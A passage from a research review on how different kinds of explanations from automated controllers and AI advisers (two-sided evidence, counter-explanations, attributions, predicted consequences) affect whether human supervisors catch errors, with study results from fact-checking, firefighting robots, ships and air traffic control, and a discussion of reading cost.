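| Recommendation with evidence for and against | 0.201 |
| Evidence for and against on request, no recommendation | 0.230 |

The differences between the groups were not significant (p = 0.154). The group closest to Miller's proposal, with evidence on request, had the worst average, close to the 0.25 that always answering 50% would give. Adding evidence for and against to a recommendation brought no improvement over the recommendation alone, which is the most relevant comparison for a supervisor. Each person made only four estimates, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect in either direction. Kornowicz also did not score right and wrong recommendations separately, so it is unclear whether the evidence changed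 people's ability to tell them apart.

Participants who could request evidence made limited use of it. Only 63% opened it for all four individuals, and most people who looked at both sides opened them within seconds of each other. When describing how they decided, 92% of participants without help mentioned at least one fact about the individuals, compared with 51% to 66% in the other groups. Kornowicz suggests that people may have handed some of their thinking over to the system, the opposite of what Miller hoped for.

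Several differences could explain why Le and colleagues found a benefit and Kornowicz did not. Kornowicz's participants had to weigh up 20 features instead of six, and those in the evaluative group had to ask for the evidence. The models' accuracy may also matter. Kornowicz's model was right about 15 of the 20 individuals in the pool, or 75%, which is very close to the accuracy at which the error rates from the house-price experiment would imply no overall gain.

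In Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment, one group could explore other interpretations of the words while a recommendation stayed on the screen. This group's criterion for declaring a theme present was 0.21 lower than that of people who had no help, about the same shift as with a recommendation alone. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept a criterion close to that of people with no help. If this result carries over to control rooms, adding evidence for other options beside the controller's choice may not undo the influence of that choice.

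### Arguments for both answers

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged 20 claims written to be hard to check, half of them true and half false. One group saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation. Another saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim side by side, with no overall verdict. Each group had only 16 people.

When ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, people with the ordinary explanation answered correctly only 35% of the time, and people with both arguments 56% of the time. When the verdict was right, accuracy went the other way, from 87% to 73%. These figures can also express how often people's answers matched the verdict:

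| | Verdict with explanation | Arguments for both answers |
|---|---|---|
| Matched right verdicts | 87% | 73% |
| Matched wrong verdicts | 65% | 44% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The two-sided arguments made people agree with ChatGPT less often, but sensitivity hardly changed, so they apparently got no better at knowing when to agree. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims, so in a typical set people would lose more accuracy on the claims it got right than they would gain on the ones it got wrong.

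The participants' comments suggest why. In about 42% of cases, they went by which argument was more convincing, and ChatGPT could argue well for the wrong side. For example, one claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. The argument against correctly put him fifth, but the argument in favour repeated that he was third and cited Wikipedia. In another 27% of cases, both arguments reached the same conclusion because ChatGPT had failed to make a case for the other side, which was itself a useful clue.

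Signed attributions avoid some of this problem, since the controller's calculations determine the size of the opposing attributions. But a sentence that leaves out the sizes brings the problem back, because the reader can only judge how convincing each reason sounds.

A third group in this experiment read passages from Wikipedia without any argument from ChatGPT. They were correct 79% of the time when ChatGPT's verdict was right and 54% when it was wrong, which was not significantly different from the group with both arguments. In *Show me the evidence*, 208 participants had a task like a supervisor's, choosing between using the system's verdict and asking for more research. Some received an explanation of where two documents conflicted and how this affected the system's certainty. Whatever explanation they had, and whether the verdict was right or wrong, participants most often named the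 documents as their most useful source. For a pump operator, the equivalent would be the sensor readings.

### Comparisons that still favour the system's choice

An explanation can mention another option without being two-sided. Researchers call an explanation contrastive if it answers "why this rather than that?" In its contrastive explanations, Jose and colleagues' ship system shows only where its proposed manoeuvre is better than an alternative.

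In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested contrastive explanations on 628 people who chose exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The ordinary explanation lists reasons why Pilates suits her. In the contrastive explanation, participants first read that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, and then that Pilates does more for flexibility. The researchers predicted the popular choice with a model of how non-experts usually answer.

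The simulated AI system was right 71% of the time. When it was wrong, people followed it in 58% of cases, whether they saw the contrastive explanation or the ordinary one. Overall accuracy was also similar, at 56% and 58% respectively. People followed wrong answers about as often (59%) when they answered first and the explanation then compared the system's choice with theirs. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that this explanation was persuasive because it argued directly against the person's own answer.

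They also point out that whenever the system's choice was wrong, the alternative in the explanation was even worse, so people who picked the better of the two still made a mistake. A fairer test would sometimes include the right answer as the alternative. A controller's display has the same weakness if it compares the decision only with a clearly worse option.

People learned from the contrastive explanations. In a test without help immediately afterwards, those who had seen them answered 47% of questions correctly, compared with 39% for those who had seen the ordinary explanation and 32% for those who had never had any help. This could matter for supervisors, who need to judge decisions without relying on the controller. The study does not show whether the benefit lasts.

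### Advice in parts that can disagree

None of these experiments compared a one-sided list of attributions with a two-sided list for the same visible decision. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) came closest by showing people separate verdicts based on different parts of the input, where one part could count against the overall advice.

The 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. A language model, GPT-5.1, assessed each car three times, using the photographs, the specifications, and both together. Half the participants saw only the combined verdict, and the other half saw all three. Some people in each half also saw written explanations. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time, whether the photographs and specifications agreed or disagreed.

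| Advice accepted | Separate verdicts hidden | Separate verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agreed, advice right | 71% | 80% |
| Verdicts agreed, advice wrong | 63% | 75% |
| Verdicts disagreed, advice right | 69% | 69% |
| Verdicts disagreed, advice wrong | 54% | 53% |

Showing an agreement made people accept more advice, both right and wrong, while showing a disagreement had no effect. Over all the cars, sensitivity was almost the same with the separate verdicts hidden (0.31) as with them shown (0.30). The written explanations also raised acceptance without making people measurably better at telling right advice from wrong.

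In this experiment, disagreements did not predict whether the advice was right, so people were not wrong to ignore them. They had no way to know this, since nobody told them what a disagreement meant or whether their answers were correct. In a real system, conflicting inputs may well signal a problem, and people might learn to respond to them. Mishra and colleagues suggest explaining the conflict itself and what it implies about reliability, whereas the explanations in their study covered each part separately.

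The effect of agreement is the more worrying result for a two-sided display. When no feature opposes a decision, a supervisor may take the empty space for opposing features as confirmation. But features that agree can share a source of error. The photograph and specification verdicts looked like two opinions but came from the same language model. Two temperature readings on a pump display might likewise come from one faulty sensor. Mishra and colleagues propose showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, so that agreement doesn't falsely reassure supervisors.

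### Arguments that the system is wrong

The most encouraging results come from counter-explanations. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) studied members of the public who answered science questions and doctors who diagnosed patients from written descriptions. Each person worked through 30 problems. For each one, they gave an answer, saw a simulated AI system's advice with a confidence score, and could then change their answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the system from 0 to 10.

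Trust ratings predicted what people did next. Doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% otherwise. They rejected 68% of right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried showing a counter-explanation only when the last trust rating was above 8. It gave one or two reasons why the advice might be wrong, without rejecting the advice. For example, it might support a diagnosis of bronchitis but give another possible cause of the symptoms.

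The researchers tested this on doctors and on two groups who answered science questions, one of them with an overconfident version of the system. There were 20 or 30 people for each form of help. These are the changes at moments of high trust, compared with advice that had no counter-explanation:

| Measure | Change across the three settings |
|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 10% to 23% lower |
| Over-reliance and under-reliance added together | 19% to 36% lower |
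| Accuracy of final decisions | 8% to 20% higher |

The combined figure fell further than over-reliance, so under-reliance must also have fallen in at least some settings. People were therefore better at telling right advice from wrong, and were not just accepting less of it. It is not obvious why arguments against the advice would lead people to accept more of the right advice. Perhaps weak objections reassured them.

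Counter-explanations helped less when people saw them with every piece of advice. With the overconfident system, people whose trust was high did worse when they always saw counter-explanations than when they saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people examine the arguments less closely when they always appear. People might also examine the electricity price less closely if a pump display showed it every time, although the experiment did not test attributions.

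The content of the arguments may explain only part of the benefit. In one of the science settings, the researchers instead made people with high trust wait ten seconds before deciding, without giving them extra information. This also reduced over-reliance and improved decisions.

One-sided explanations also helped when trust was below 5, where giving reasons in favour of the advice reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31% and improved accuracy. Showing supporting reasons at low trust and counter-explanations at high trust gave the best overall results in both settings where the researchers tried the combination. A one-sided explanation may therefore suit a supervisor who keeps overriding a good controller, but it would be a poor choice for one who already accepts all of its advice.

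This would be difficult to apply in a control room. The participants learned the right answer after every problem, whereas a supervisor may never find out whether an override was necessary. Supervisors are also unlikely to rate their trust each time a pump starts, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not estimate trust accurately from people's behaviour alone. A controller could more easily show a counter-explanation when two sensors disagree or when the score is close to the threshold. The counter-explanation would then depend on the decision instead of the supervisor's trust, but this approach would need to be tested separately.

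## How supervisors of robots, ships and air traffic respond

Most participants in the experiments on opposing evidence answered questions with a computer's help. In four other experiments, participants had tasks closer to supervision. They watched over firefighting robots, approved or rejected a ship's manoeuvres, dealt with aircraft on conflicting paths, or worked out why a virtual robot had failed. Only the firefighting experiment used feature attributions, and none of the four compared a one-sided list with a two-sided one. They tested other parts of explanations, such as the alternatives a system rejected and the likely results of each option.

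### Robots that hand over sensitive decisions

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, had 72 people each supervise two robots in a simulated burning building much like the one in Pietroianu's thesis. As in that study, each robot left the more morally sensitive decisions to the participant, who could also take back the others. The robots predicted the sensitivity of each decision on a scale from 0 to 6. One handed over decisions it rated above 3.5, which came to 71% of them, while the other handed over those it rated above 5.0, which came to 19%.

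The predictions came from four formulas, one for each type of decision. The researchers fitted them to ratings from 54 people, using features that experts at the Rotterdam fire brigade considered important. For sending in a firefighter to rescue a critically injured victim, the formula starts at 6.47 and subtracts:

- 0.050 for each minute left before the building may collapse
- 1.91 if the temperature is below the safety threshold
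- 0.48 if the victim is close to the source of the fire

The predicted sensitivity is 4.47 when 40 minutes are left, the temperature is high and the victim is far from the source. The first robot would leave this decision to the participant, and the second would make it alone.

A third of the participants saw a picture of the SHAP attributions for the prediction, with an average prediction as the baseline. For example, if the average case had 60 minutes left, having 40 would contribute −0.050 × (40 − 60) = +1.0, and having 80 would contribute −1.0. The paper's text does not explain how the picture distinguished positive from negative contributions.

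Here, a positive attribution is a reason for the person to decide, and a negative one is a reason for the robot to decide. The signs don't show whether to send in the firefighter. For example, a low temperature makes a rescue safer but has a negative attribution, so a participant in a hurry could easily mistake it for a reason against the rescue.

Another third saw the possible good and bad consequences of both options, in a picture designed to look similar. In the simulation, putting out a fire before evacuating a victim sometimes brought down iron that blocked the exit, while evacuating first sometimes let the fire spread. The researchers wrote these consequences in advance, and the robot did not calculate them. The remaining participants saw only the situation, the options and the predicted sensitivity, which were shown to everyone.

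### When people took decisions back

The robot chose who should make each decision, and Verhagen and colleagues measured agreement by calculating how many of these choices each participant left unchanged. They ranked all 144 results, two for each person, so an average group would have a mean rank of 72.5. A higher rank means fewer interventions.

| | No additional information | Feature attributions | Consequences |
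|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the robot (mean rank) | 80.3 | 78.1 | 59.0 |
| Interventions were the weakest part of human control | 16% | 10% | 4% |
| Experience of being in control was the weakest part | 16% | 17% | 24% |

People who saw consequences intervened significantly more often than those who saw attributions or received no additional information, mostly to make decisions themselves. The latter two groups behaved similarly.

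The consequences group also seemed to intervene more selectively. With the more autonomous robot, they took back a growing share of decisions as the predicted sensitivity rose above 4.1. This share hardly changed in the attributions group, even though the attributions explained that prediction. The pattern is only suggestive, because each point is based on an average of about 25 decisions and the researchers did not test the trend.

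Earlier survey answers had suggested that people become uncomfortable letting a robot decide once the sensitivity exceeds about 4.2. The researchers therefore treated any decision above that level that the robot kept as one the participant should take back. On average, participants took back only 27% of these decisions.

But a sensitive decision is not necessarily wrong. Both robots followed firefighting guidelines, and the type of explanation had no significant effect on the share of victims rescued. Some participants may have taken over decisions the robot would have made equally well. The experiment is better evidence about people's willingness to take responsibility than about their ability to catch errors.

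Willingness to intervene may matter most for human control. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) describes a focus group in which two experts argued that missed interventions are a more serious problem than needless ones, because someone who steps in unnecessarily still keeps responsibility. Good judgement is a stricter standard than willingness, since needless overrides can also do harm.

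The last two rows of the table come from a combined score for human control with five parts: the experience of being in control, awareness of the situation, understanding of the robot, correct interventions and a sense of responsibility. The weakest part determined the score, which did not differ significantly between the explanations (p = 0.17). The separate parts are more informative, and all the experts in the focus group agreed. Among people who saw consequences, interventions limited the score less often, but time pressure, discomfort or difficulty in keeping an overview limited it more often.

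### The over-trust that the researchers expected

Verhagen and colleagues had registered their hypotheses before the experiment. They thought attributions could cause over-trust by making people overestimate the robot's abilities, and that giving no additional information could cause it by leaving people with an incomplete picture. With the more autonomous robot, they predicted that consequences would lead to the lowest trust in both its abilities and its morals. They expected trust in its morals to be highest with no additional information and intermediate with attributions.

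The results did not support these predictions. The type of explanation had no significant effect on trust in the robots' abilities (p = 0.25) or morals (p = 0.26). Average trust was high for both robots, between 5.4 and 5.9 on a scale from 0 to 7. With only 24 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

The experiment also could not show whether people trusted the robots too much. The robots were consistent and followed the guidelines, so high trust may have been reasonable. A test of over-trust needs a robot that sometimes makes mistakes. In the experiment, attributions did not noticeably raise trust or make people much more likely to intervene.

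The robot's autonomy had clearer effects. People trusted the morals of the less autonomous robot more and left more of its choices unchanged. Yet only 53% of participants later reported noticing any difference between the robots, although one handed over almost four times as many decisions as the other. A plant operator might be just as slow to notice a change to a controller's threshold, and attributions measured from the baseline would not reveal it.

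### Officers and a proposed manoeuvre

The four officers in Jose and colleagues' ship study each watched four encounters with other vessels and decided whether to accept the system's manoeuvre.

| Encounter | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| One vessel, head-on | 4 | 0 |
| One vessel, crossing | 4 | 0 |
| Two vessels, both head-on | 1 | 3 |
| Two vessels, both crossing | 3 | 1 |

In the encounter with two head-on vessels, three officers wanted to contact the other ships and then make a manoeuvre that breaks a traffic rule. The system's penalties do not cover agreements with another crew, so even a full two-sided list of the penalties would have left out the officers' main reason for declining.

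One officer said that seeing an alternative had made it easier to accept the manoeuvre in this encounter. This must have been the only officer who accepted it. The explanation gave only an advantage of the system's choice, so one-sided information may have persuaded the officer, but the decision could also have been sound. The study had no correct answers to compare the decision with and no trials without explanations.

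The choice of alternative limited what the officers could learn. The researchers picked a type of manoeuvre for each encounter, such as slowing down or turning to port, and the software found the manoeuvre of that type with the lowest total penalty. The system's own choice has the lowest penalty overall, so no alternative could score better. Three of the officers wanted to choose the alternative themselves, and one pointed out that ships rarely slow down to avoid a collision. Comparing the system's choice with a manoeuvre that officers would rarely make does little to help them decide whether to override it.

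On average, the officers rated the explanations useful for understanding the system, but they were less sure that the information was enough to make a decision. The screen lacked some of the tools they normally use, such as radar plotting and a live camera. In the first encounter, one officer paid little attention to the explanation because the planned path on the map was clear enough.

### What the system expected to see

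Another way to explain an unexpected action is to show what would have had to be different for the system to act as people wanted. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) did this with pictures in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*. Their program had learned a world model, which predicts how its surroundings will look after an action. They added a reverse model, trained on the same experience in reverse order, which uses an action and its result to generate a picture of how the surroundings should have looked beforehand.

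Seventy people watched recordings of the program failing to make coffee in a game world similar to Minecraft. The recipes used odd ingredients such as lava so that common sense would help little. In each of the four recordings, the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object. Participants had to identify the object and what had happened to it, and a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being correct. Everyone saw snapshots from the recording, and 37 people also saw what the program had expected at each of those moments.

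| What had changed | Correct without expected views | Correct with expected views |
|---|---|---|
| An unneeded object was missing | 3% | 27% |
| A needed object had moved | 33% | 86% |
| Something blocked a needed object | 27% | 62% |
| A needed object was missing | 42% | 84% |
| All recordings | 27% | 65% |

The differences were significant for every recording. People with the extra pictures also reported a lower workload and took about as long as the others, roughly three and a half minutes per recording.

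The task suited this kind of explanation unusually well. The program had trained in an unchanging world, and the researchers had deliberately made it bad at coping with surprises. Its expected view therefore closely resembled the room before anyone tampered with it, and participants could look for the difference. They also knew that the program had failed, and one of the snapshots came from the moment it went wrong. A supervisor, by contrast, has to notice the problem first, often before any harm is done.

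This information could still help expose a faulty reading. Suppose the cooling controller starts the second pump, and the screen shows that the controller would have left it off if the water had been 24 degrees. If a separate thermometer shows 24 degrees, the operator has a good reason to doubt the decision.

The extra pictures also raised trust (p ≈ 0.034), although everyone had watched the program fail four times. Understanding why a system fails can make people more comfortable with it even when it is no more reliable.

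### One air traffic experiment, two papers

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft safely apart. The automated system in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, by Hurter, Degas and colleagues, was a program that suggests new flight paths when aircraft are about to come too close. It generates many solutions and repeatedly varies the better ones, looking for short paths that avoid conflicts and need few changes of direction. The 21 participants were 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training.

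Each participant tried three displays:

- The "black box" showed the recommended paths, the instructions to give to each aircraft and the smallest distance there would be between them.
- The heat map added green areas where the program had found safe paths and red areas where it had found conflicts.
- The storyboard showed the solution step by step, along with a less efficient alternative and the latest moment at which the aircraft could still turn safely.

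Participants watched the traffic for 45 seconds, studied the display for 30 to 60 seconds, and then drew the solution they would use themselves. The published results cover ratings, interviews and brain recordings. They do not compare the drawings with the program's suggestions, a comparison that could have shown when people overrode the program and whether they were right to do so.

Participants found the black box significantly more acceptable than the heat map (p = 0.033) or the storyboard (p < 0.001). All 11 experts and six of the students preferred it. Experts described it as straightforward and quicker to use, and some participants worried that the heat map would hide important information on the radar screen. Those who favored the heat map liked being able to find their own solution within the green areas, which could let them account for things the program ignores, such as turbulence.

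Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026) appear to contradict this in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*. They report that people were more willing to use the system with the heat map than the black box (p = 0.048), and that an index of mental workload based on brain activity was lower with the heat map (p = 0.034).

The two papers almost certainly report the same experiment, so the second is not an independent test. Both describe 11 experts and 10 students, with the same ages, numbers of women and men, and mix of jobs, at the same simulator in Toulouse. The program and research project are also the same, and the later paper cites the earlier one for details of the interviews. The later paper leaves out the storyboard and analyses one scenario for each display instead of two.

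The conflict over acceptance is therefore hard to explain. Both papers combine the same two questions, about wanting to use the tool and liking its interface, but report opposite preferences. The later paper's statistical test shows that the ratings differed but not which display was rated higher, and in its interview summary experts still favour the black box. In the earlier paper, nearly all the average ratings are multiples of one ninth, which 21 answers would not normally produce, so the averages may cover only nine people. Until someone reconciles the two analyses, neither preference is a sound basis for designing a display.

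The lower workload is also weak evidence, because the display accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the index. Cartocci and colleagues also acknowledge that fatigue or stress can affect such recordings, and that without data on speed, accuracy and errors they cannot tell whether a lower workload led to better work.

### Time pressure and experience

Hurter and colleagues recommend explanations for training, planning and reviewing decisions afterwards, but advise against giving them when someone has to decide quickly. Many participants said they would need extra time to compare the program's reasoning with their own, and that this could distract them from the rest of the traffic. Several wanted to call up the tools only when they needed them.

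This advice is based on what people said rather than on measured errors, but the experiment probably understated the problem. Participants handled one conflict at a time, while a working controller watches a whole sector. The ship's officers were under even less pressure, since they could pause and rewind the video. Only the firefighting participants had to keep up with events, as their clock counted down a minute every six seconds. Even they had pauses for questionnaires, and their mission lasted at most 15 minutes. None of these experiments tested someone who had watched a reliable system for hours before it made a mistake.

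The air traffic experts usually compared the program's solution with their own and assumed theirs was better. Students gave both solutions equal weight, trusted the program more (p = 0.009), and more often doubted themselves when the solutions differed. Students may therefore be more prone to over-reliance and experts to under-reliance, but neither paper reports how often either happened.

The experts sometimes had a goal that the program's criteria did not include. The program tends to change the paths of only a few aircraft, while experienced controllers may move several so that no single flight has a long detour. An expert can see from a list of the criteria that fairness between flights is missing. The firefighting participants, mostly university students and graduates, were less likely to notice such an omission. Attributions might have been more useful to actual firefighters, but the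 experiment did not test this.

### Which explanations give grounds to override

Suppose the cooling controller wants to start the second pump, and the operator wonders whether to stop it. The screen could give any of these explanations:

| What it explains | Example |
|---|---|
| What the controller weighed | Warm water and a heavy load counted for starting the pump, and expensive electricity counted against it. |
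| Why it rejected the alternative | Starting the pump will keep the water cooler than leaving it off. |
| What would have changed its decision | It would have left the pump off if the water had been at 24 degrees. |
| What will follow | With the pump, the water will cool to 27 degrees at an extra cost of 60 euros. Without it, the water will reach 32 degrees, and the limit is 35. |

Only the last explanation gives the operator a direct reason to override. The plant can do without the second pump, and leaving it off will save 60 euros. The others are equally true, but the operator has to add something to them. An attribution becomes a reason to override if the operator knows that a reading is wrong, that the controller has given a feature too much weight, or that something important is missing from the list. A comparison that gives only the advantages of the controller's choice offers no such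 reason by itself, but it could if it also included the alternative's advantages, here the lower cost.

The experiments fit this reasoning but do not prove it. In the firefighting experiment, showing consequences led to more interventions, while showing attributions did not. The air traffic experts' favourite display showed the planned paths and the resulting distance between aircraft, but not the program's reasons. One of the ship's officers was also satisfied with the path on the map. Experienced people may be able to judge a decision from its expected results without knowing how the system reached it.

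The difference between reasons and consequences may not fully explain the firefighting result. The consequences covered both options and included good and bad outcomes, while the attributions explained a single score about who should decide. Verhagen and colleagues would have needed to test attributions for the rescue decision itself, or consequences for just one option, to find out which difference mattered.

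They could also write accurate consequences because they had programmed the fire. A real controller has to predict consequences, and the same faults can affect both its predictions and its decisions. If a jammed sensor shows the water as far too hot, the forecast of 32 degrees will be wrong, and the operator may see no reason to object. The forecast for the override needs as much care as the one for the controller's choice, since the operator will have to deal with the results of overriding.

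One advantage of consequences here is that the operator can check them as time passes. If the pump has been running for 20 minutes and the temperature reading has not changed, something is wrong with the pump, the sensor or the forecast. The attributions can then help the operator find the fault by showing which readings mattered most to the decision. But the pump is already running by then, so this is useful only where the operator can still reverse the decision without much harm. For example, a ship's officer who waits to see whether a turn works may not have enough room to make another.

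## What it costs to read an explanation

An explanation takes time and effort to read whether or not it improves the decision. This matters more in a control room than in most experiments, because while the operator of the cooling plant reads about the second pump, nobody may be watching the other equipment. A two-sided explanation usually takes more effort to read than a one-sided one, so it has to improve judgement enough to justify the extra effort.

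### The parts of the cost

To use the pump's bar chart, the operator has to do four things:

1. Find the features that matter for this decision.
2. Decode each bar, which means reading its direction and its length.
3. Weigh the supporting features against the opposing ones.
4. Check the result against the situation, for example by comparing the water temperature with a second thermometer.

Adding the opposing bar for the electricity price makes every step longer. The operator has to find three bars instead of two and check one more reading. Decoding takes more care because the operator can no longer ignore the signs, as they could in a one-sided chart where all the bars point the same way. Weighing probably lengthens the most, since a one-sided chart has no opposing features to weigh. But an operator who sees only supporting features and wants to judge the decision properly has to think of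 the opposing ones unaided, so including the price bar may save that operator effort.

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while using both kinds of chart. The students predicted a model's output, such as whether it had rated a wine as high or low quality, from five features. With signed bars, they all settled on judging which side had the larger total. They often looked only at the longest bars and turned to the short ones when the two sides were close.

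One student counted the bars on each side, which is quick but unreliable. If electricity were so expensive that its attribution was −0.60, the pump's chart would still have two bars for starting and one against, even though the attributions would add up to −0.10.

When the students saw only supporting bars, they had no common method. Some looked for earlier cases with similar values, and some guessed which output each feature favoured and then added up the bars. Others ignored the features' values and looked for patterns in the lengths of the bars, an unreliable method. A few became confused and stopped using the explanation. Showing the signs therefore seems to have made the charts easier to use. However, these students could not see the model's output, so they did not know what the supporting bars supported. A supervisor would know, because they see the decision.

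Charts with more bars also take longer to read. In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) timed 305 people as they studied charts of a model that predicts house prices. Each additional bar added about 5% to the reading time, so a chart with 12 bars would take nearly 50% longer to read than one with four. The participants were memorizing the charts for a test, and more than 1,000 others had failed the screening, so operators might need more or less time per bar. The bars also showed the model's general weights, not attributions for one house. In a second experiment, one participant found negative values confusing because "increasing" then meant a change in the negative direction.

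Charts that are quick to read can still be hard to use. In that second experiment, people read a bar chart faster than a set of line graphs but were worse at working out how the predicted price would change if a feature changed.

### How researchers measure it

Time is the easiest measure, but it depends on when timing starts and stops. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added explanations from a language model to plots of AI decisions. In the main sample of 128 people, the median time on a page rose only from 21.4 to 22.7 seconds, which could be due to chance. In a second sample of 63 people, it rose by between 80% and 158%, depending on the scenario. The times included entering ratings, and people could switch to other browser tabs, so the researchers did not treat the times as a measure of mental load.

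In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations appeared word by word, and timing started only after the last word. The recorded times therefore leave out any reading people did while the text was appearing.

Researchers use questionnaires to ask people how hard they worked. The best known is the NASA Task Load Index, a set of rating scales that people fill in after a task. But ratings can miss real differences. In Abdul and colleagues' study, participants rated all the charts as about equally demanding, averaging 5.8 out of 7, although the line graphs took longer to read. Each participant saw only one kind of chart, so they had nothing to compare it with.

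In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) describe workload as the relationship between the mental resources a task demands and those a person has available. A secondary task can measure how much of those resources is left over. For example, an operator reading about the pump might also have to press a button whenever a light comes on. If they respond more slowly than usual, the explanation is taking up attention that other equipment might need. This measure seems especially suitable for supervisors, who nearly always have something else to watch.

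Eye-tracking could show whether an operator looked at the opposing bar, but how long they looked is harder to interpret. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) describes a news-reading experiment in which people's eyes rested longer on AI-generated texts than on human-written ones, which may mean the AI texts were harder to process. But an operator might look at the electricity price for a long time because it is confusing or because it is important. Sanneman and colleagues note that eye-tracking and other bodily measures, such as heart rate, are difficult to use outside experiments.

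According to one review of earlier research, some studies found that explanations increase workload, some found that they reduce it by making critical information easier to access, and others found that they make little difference.

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, found little difference in a task much like a supervisor's. Their participants decided whether a model's alerts were correct, with and without a plot of signed SHAP values. In the first experiment, 102 students judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, based on five features:

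| | Without SHAP plot | With SHAP plot |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 59% | 61% |
| Self-rated mental effort (1 to 9) | 4.74 | 4.81 |

Statistical tests ruled out a difference of five percentage points in accuracy or half a point in effort. A second experiment, with 57 people and 13 features, also found no significant difference in either measure, and its data on time were inconclusive.

The plots did change what people thought about. In one case, a feature about higher education counted against the alert. When explaining their answers, 8 of 27 people with the plot mentioned this feature, compared with 1 of 17 people without the plot. An opposing attribution can therefore draw attention to something people would otherwise overlook, but in this experiment that did not make them measurably more accurate.

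### When people bother to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is partly a choice, whereas researchers have often blamed it on bias or misplaced trust. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain by getting it right, though perhaps not consciously. Accepting the answer takes no effort, so an explanation should reduce over-reliance if it makes checking much easier, but not if checking it takes about as much effort as solving the original problem.

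They tested this account with mazes. Participants decided which of four exits was the real one, and a simulated AI system suggested an answer that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was the system's path through the maze. Whenever the answer was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could find the mistake. The five studies had 731 participants in total, and the second and third reused some results from earlier ones.

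| Study | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (340 people) | Size of the maze, and whether the path was highlighted | The path reduced over-reliance in large mazes, but not in small or medium ones |
| 2 (340 people) | Highlighted path or written directions ("left, up, right") | Over-reliance was higher with written directions |
| 3 (286 people) | How obvious the mistake was | Over-reliance was lowest when the path changed colour after crossing a wall |
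| 4 (114 people) | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer | Over-reliance was lower with the larger bonus |
| 5 (76 people) | How much pay people would give up for an explanation | People gave up more in harder mazes, and more for a highlighted path than for written directions |

The written directions described the same path, but following them step by step took so much effort that they helped no more than having no explanation. When the path changed colour at the wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version. In the fifth study, people could earn 100 credits without an explanation or fewer credits with one. They gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

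Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the highlighted path to help in medium mazes as well, but their results did not show this. They suggest that these mazes were not difficult enough. That may be right, but they had no independent way to determine in advance how difficult a maze needed to be for the path to help.

A path through a wall proves that the answer is wrong, but feature attributions provide no such proof. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that SHAP values do not necessarily reveal whether a prediction is correct. For instance, the pump's bars would not show that a temperature sensor had jammed.

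Figliè and colleagues cite a 2024 study, *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. According to its title, feature-based explanations reduced over-reliance for easy decisions but not for hard ones, the reverse of the result with mazes. This may be because anyone can see that a path crosses a wall, but a person needs some idea of how much weight a feature should have to see that it has too much.

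The account also suggests that operators may stop reading explanations when errors are rare, even where reading them is worthwhile for the plant. A larger bonus made people check more, but an operator whose controller is right 95% of the time will find nothing wrong in 19 of every 20 decisions. Each explanation takes effort to read, and the benefit of catching an occasional error may go mainly to the plant's owner.

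### Skipped, too long or in the way

The participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* read selectively. They predicted whether university students would drop out, then saw an AI system's prediction and could change their answer. In 45% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on this second step. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to choose the wrong answer to show they were paying attention. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed the instruction.

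People took 1.9 times as long when the important data were highlighted as when they saw only a prediction, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with text, though all three formats gave the same content. They took about half as long when the system agreed with them as when it disagreed, and everyone who saw the case containing the hidden instruction already agreed with the system.

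Overall, people's final answers were right 75% of the time when they took less than two seconds and 67% of the time when they took more than 20, probably because they spent longer on harder cases. The danger for a supervisor is a wrong decision that looks normal, because it gives them no reason to slow down.

A partial explanation is sometimes enough. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studied software that chooses actions based on its beliefs, goals and preferences. In one example, a robot fetches its staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six items, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out and that the robot prefers the kitchen to the coffee shop. If someone asks why it took its own card instead of borrowing one, the answer needs only two items, that it has a card and that it prefers to use its own.

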